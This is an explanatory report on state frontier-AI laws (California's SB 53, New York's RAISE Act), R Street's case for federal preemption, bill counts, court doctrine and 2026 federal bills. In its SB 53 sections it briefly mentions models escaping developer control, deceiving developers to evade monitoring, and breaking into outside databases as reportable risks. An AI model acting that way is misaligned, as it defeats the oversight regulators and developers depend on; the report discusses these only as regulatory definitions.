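SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates.

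A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In such an incident, the model could give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The developer must explain in the framework how it tests for these dangers, at what point it considers a model dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft.

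Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers give basic facts such as the model's intended uses, while large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

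Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists both kinds of incident in New York's final act.

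The whistleblower section protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Only the attorney general can seek fines for violations of the law's publication and reporting rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

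Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine if the company skips the tests. But if the company runs them properly, releases the model anyway, and the model later helps someone carry out an attack, SB 53 by itself imposes no penalty for the release. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable, but SB 53 dropped that ban, along with the audits and the penalties tied to training costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states moved from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

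SB 53 nearly included an audit requirement. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators left them out of the final law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened SB 53 after tech industry lobbying.

### What R Street said about SB 53

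R Street does not appear to have published a letter or paper devoted to SB 53. In his *American Spectator* column after the signing, Greenhut called SB 1047 "a convoluted mess" and wrote mostly about two chatbot bills. He complained that Newsom had signed "some problematic ones" but did not name SB 53.

R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, almost certainly also by Greenhut, does name SB 53. ChatGPT wrote most of its opening two paragraphs on California's new laws, as the column then discloses. The columnist said he could not "take issue with its summary", so he presumably accepts its three criticisms: that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, that compliance could be a heavy burden, and that, as "some argue", the law penalizes paperwork and not harmful outcomes. He also wrote that most of the session's AI bills were "manageable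 for the industry", a mild judgment by R Street's standards.

The worry about secrets is weak, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. The more interesting complaint, about paperwork, appeared earlier in an analysis for Chamber of Progress, a trade group that also signed the New York letter. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes the analysis as saying that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That description is fair, but in New York, R Street and Chamber of Progress had objected to holding developers responsible for harm. If a state may not penalize developers for harm or for failing to document their precautions, it can do little except punish the person who misused the model. That person may be abroad or dead, and if a model acts on its own, there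 may be no such person.

### Other views of the two laws

Free-market groups disagree about SB 53, and some of R Street's usual allies like it. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised it for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely information about risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic, which would have to comply, also favored the transparency requirements and argued, according to Semafor, that companies might otherwise have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety.

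Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* made a similar argument in defense of New York's law. It compared the act to the cybersecurity rules that New York imposed on financial firms in 2017, which also require companies to have a security program, document it and report breaches. It noted that Wall Street "did not relocate to Delaware". Banks have many other reasons to stay in New York, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence that AI companies would stay. But an AI company would gain little by moving, since the act applies to developers that offer their models in New York, wherever they are based.

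Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has instead complained that transparency is not enough. A developer can publish a weak framework and follow it. Competitors, journalists and legislators can see that it is weak, which may embarrass the company into improving it. But SB 53 doesn't let the state order a stronger one.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which includes the transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports that Bailey found in the California and New York laws and adds the outside audits that both states had dropped. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from President Trump, saying of her state that "we're pretty independent".

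*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes signs of a consensus among states on published safety frameworks. States might also share the work of supervision. Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

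There is still little evidence of how well SB 53 works, and California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law's approach, and some of them have since taken jobs at Anthropic and at the California office that receives the incident reports. But they list basic questions the state has yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also say the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Part of the problem is that the statute counts a stolen model as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it may not count a model that breaks into an outside database if nobody is hurt. New York's June 2025 bill would have required a report of either event if it showed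 an increased risk of critical harm, but the final act uses California's narrower approach.

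## Why does R Street want Congress to override state AI laws?

R Street wants Congress to override many state AI laws because it thinks a few large states will otherwise set the rules for the whole country. Under its plan, states would keep their general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, while Congress would decide what AI developers must do in advance.

### The moratorium and the 2025 testimony

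In May 2024, Thierer proposed a "learning period", a moratorium on new AI regulation. A year later the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. In R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, which City Journal first published later that month, Thierer wrote that the vote had "cleared the way for blue-state lawmakers". He named California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, whose legislatures were together considering more than 240 AI bills, about a quarter of the national total.

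Thierer (2025) made a fuller case to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He argued that AI systems serve a national market and become more valuable as more people use them, so companies will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. He said the common defense of states as laboratories, where one state tries a policy and the others watch, fails when one or two large states' experiments bind everyone else. He added that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that it can remove barriers between states, and that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

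Some Democratic governors shared Thierer's worry about differing state rules. He quoted New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who had said a week earlier that such rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Three months later she signed the RAISE Act and boasted that it set the "national standard", which Thierer had said New York should not do.

Thierer also pointed out that Congress has overridden state rules before, for airlines, railroads and medical devices among others. These precedents only partly support his case. For railroads and medical devices, federal safety rules replaced state ones. The 1978 airline law is closer to a moratorium, because it stopped states from regulating fares and routes just as Congress was ending federal control of both. But federal officials continued to regulate aircraft safety.

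### What Congress would take over

Thierer wanted Congress to bar states from regulating frontier models and the companies that build them, and from requiring audits or impact assessments meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. For other matters, he proposed a permanent working group of federal and state officials under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group could, for example, agree on common definitions for state laws on child safety.

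Suppose a hospital uses software that unfairly screens out older job applicants. Under Thierer's plan, the state could still use its age discrimination law to sue the hospital, but it couldn't require the hospital to test the software before using it. Only Congress could require testing, and Thierer would want it to rely on existing federal civil rights standards.

He argues that states should stay out of frontier safety because their officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. That is a good objection to a law like SB 1047, which might have required a state to prove in court that a model posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone build a weapon. It is a weaker objection to SB 53, because California doesn't need classified intelligence to check whether a company has published a safety framework. Sorting through incident reports takes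 expertise, but states can hire people who have it.

Thierer would have NIST and CAISI oversee frontier models instead, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. But NIST is not a regulator, so if Congress blocked the state laws without first giving NIST new powers, nobody could enforce safety rules written for frontier models until it did.

States would keep a fair amount of authority. They could enforce their general laws, decide how police, schools and election officials use AI, and run regulatory sandboxes. They could also pass "right to compute" laws like Montana's, which protects people's access to computing power. Thierer also conceded that Congress might let states regulate some aspects of AI development.

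He was also open to new federal rules, including "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules", if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. He went further in February 2026 in the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*. He wrote it with Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. They called the RAISE Act and SB 53 "more moderate than their previous iterations" and said Congress could "easily federalize those standards" by letting CAISI set similar guidelines.

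Thierer objects to a law like SB 53 partly because it comes from a state. A developer might publish much the same documents under a federal version, but federal guidelines may be voluntary, whereas California can seek fines from a large developer that ignores its law.

### How many state AI laws are there?

Thierer most often cites the number of state bills as evidence of a patchwork of AI laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported in May that legislators had introduced a thousand in just over four months, almost eight a day. Thierer repeated the figure in City Journal and in his testimony. It is roughly accurate, but it counts proposed bills, most of which fail.

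The lobbying and tracking firm MultiState published a fuller count in November. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that legislators had introduced 1,136 AI-related bills that year and enacted 136, or 12 percent. Of those laws, 110 put no duties on private companies that build or use AI. Many of these restrict deepfakes, and others govern the state's own use of AI or set up a task force to study it.

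That leaves 26 laws, about 2 percent of the bills introduced. Most are narrow. Oregon's, for instance, stops software from using a nurse's professional title, and New Mexico's requires the state nursing board to set standards for AI in nursing. MultiState classed only five as broad, including SB 53 and the Texas act. None resembled Colorado's law. The count was slightly too early to include the RAISE Act.

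The list also fits poorly with Thierer's account of blue states imposing their will on everyone else. More than half of the 26 laws came from outside the four states he named. California passed the most, with eight, but Texas came second with four. New York passed two, and Colorado and Illinois passed one each.

Other counts put the number of relevant bills well below 1,000. In *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect private companies, leaving out those that merely mention AI or change criminal law. About 9 percent of the 210 became law. *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills* estimated that around 40 percent of the thousand weren't really about AI, and that no more than 40 or so bills a year matter for frontier development. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, a former White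 House official who had called for federal preemption of state AI safety laws, said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

Frazier and Thierer later gave a higher total for 2025, with more than 180 measures passed out of over 1,200. The number is still growing, with more than 1,500 bills under consideration in June 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

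A few laws from large states could still cause the problem Thierer describes. But to show that there is a patchwork, he would need to point to laws that conflict, or that cost much more to follow together than separately. His best evidence is a 2024 survey of state proposals, which found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system". If many of those proposals became law, a small company would need a lawyer to tell it which definitions covered its product. The frontier laws of New York and California are easier to reconcile, since New York largely copied California's.

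### The Colorado job forecast

*Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* (Frazier and Thierer, late 2025) cited an "independent analysis" of Colorado's original AI law that forecast "over 30,000 lost jobs" and $5.5 billion in lost output. The figures match a report by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank. The report modeled three possible effects of the law on companies that develop AI, and the essay used by far the largest.

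| What the institute assumed | Fewer jobs in Colorado in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital investment is 17% lower | 328 |
| Venture capital investment is about 40% lower | 764 |
| The whole tech sector adds 40% less to economic growth | 30,359 |

Both percentages come from a study of European venture capital after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect. It found that investors made at least 17 percent fewer deals and put about 40 percent less money into an average deal, compared with the United States. The Common Sense Institute got the 30,359 figure by applying the 40 percent to the growth of Colorado's entire tech sector, which it says accounts for a fifth of the state's economy.

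The European study gives no reason to expect that. It measured venture deals, but most of a tech sector's growth comes from companies already operating. The EU law also covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while Colorado's covered only AI used in consequential decisions. The middle figure of 764 is more defensible, though it still depends on the assumption that Colorado's law would have deterred investors as much as Europe's did. It is about a fortieth of the number Frazier and Thierer cited.

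The model predicts slower hiring, so most of the "lost" jobs are ones that companies would never have created. The institute separately estimated that businesses using AI would shed about 40,000 jobs, but it assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, and it mostly left out benefits to consumers. Because the law never took effect, nobody can check these forecasts.

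### When do courts strike down state laws?

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts also use it to strike down some state laws when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A law that favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors almost always fails. If a law treats both alike, a challenger must show that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefits, and challengers rarely succeed.

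Frazier and Thierer compared two Supreme Court cases. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which had forced trucking companies to go around Iowa or use smaller trucks. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, even though most of the farms were in other states. Frazier and Thierer argued that AI is more like the trucks, because a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and the rest differently, but even the richest lab can't afford to train two models to meet two states' standards.

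SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, so a lab can comply with both using a single model. A bank can also change how it handles loan applications from one state without retraining the software. Differing state laws would be a serious problem if they told labs how to train their models or what the models should say.

The cases are not very encouraging for R Street. Iowa lost partly because it had little evidence that the longer trucks were more dangerous, so a state with good evidence of AI risks would be in a better position. In the pork case, the justices ruled that large effects outside the state were not enough on their own to strike down a law. It would also be hard to argue that SB 53 protects local companies from outsiders, since most of the leading American AI labs are based in California.

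None of this limits Congress, which can use its power over interstate commerce to override even a constitutional state law. Thierer said that Congress should act without waiting for the courts. The law allows it to, so whether it should is a question of policy.

### The case for letting states act

Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, answered Frazier in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*. She accused him of ignoring states' rights and said that federal preemption would let whichever party held power in Washington make "all the rules, all the time". She also cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. This legal argument is weak because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

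Her political argument is better. If Washington makes all the rules, a strict Congress can impose its rules on Texas and Utah too. R Street has reason to take this seriously, because it wants national rules only if they are light, and it can't choose who will write them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

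Gonzalez and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier have both defended state action while Congress fails to act. In the report behind the Colorado job forecast, the Common Sense Institute lent them some support by noting that members of the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, introduced more than 150 AI bills and passed none. Thierer had replied to this kind of argument in City Journal, where he wrote that a likely failure by Congress didn't entitle states to "free rein over the national marketplace". His point is reasonable, but the moratorium would have stopped the states for ten years even if Congress passed nothing to replace their laws.

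Some opponents of preemption also think that AI changes too fast for a single national rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they value experiments more than uniformity, and point out that states already regulate many areas where AI is used, such as policing and education. Colorado's experience supports them to some extent. Colorado passed an ambitious law, the other states declined to copy it in 2025, and Colorado then narrowed it before any company had to comply. But businesses still had to prepare for a law whose contents and starting date kept changing.

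### The executive order and the 2026 bills

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, President Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

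An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's original law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

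The threat of losing money or being sued may have made some legislators more cautious, but it didn't stop them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more and more.

That month R Street opposed one possible route to preemption. According to press reports, the White House was considering a deal in which tech companies would support several online safety bills and get some preemption of state AI laws in return. In R Street's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026), Josh Withrow and Thierer argued that two of the bills violated the First Amendment. One, the Kids Online Safety Act, would make platforms responsible for protecting minors from harms such as anxiety and depression. The other would make app stores verify every user's age.

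They also expected the companies to get little in return. They warned of "Swiss cheese" preemption, in which existing state AI laws would survive, states would pass more, and Congress would add new federal requirements. R Street evidently cares more about protecting free speech than about securing preemption at all costs.

The main bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Its several cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. An earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect minors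 and regulate companies that use AI.

The Obernolte-Franklin bill is close to Thierer's proposal on frontier models and includes the kind of transparency rules he said Congress might consider. But it would require independent audits of some developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). R Street objected to outside audits in New York, so it would have to decide whether a single national rule is worth accepting them.

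The November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, made Thierer more pessimistic. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the vote, he predicted that Democrats would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House on a comprehensive AI law. He expected that, without such a law, states would add more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms, and introduce new ones on robots.

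Londono (2026), another free-market writer, was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, published by the Cato Institute. He reasoned that Democrats might accept modest rules because any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. However, a modest federal law might not displace stricter state ones. On November 19, Broadband Breakfast reported, Trahan published a plan for the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal act. If Congress adopts that version, developers will have a national standard but will still have to follow the laws of the strictest states.
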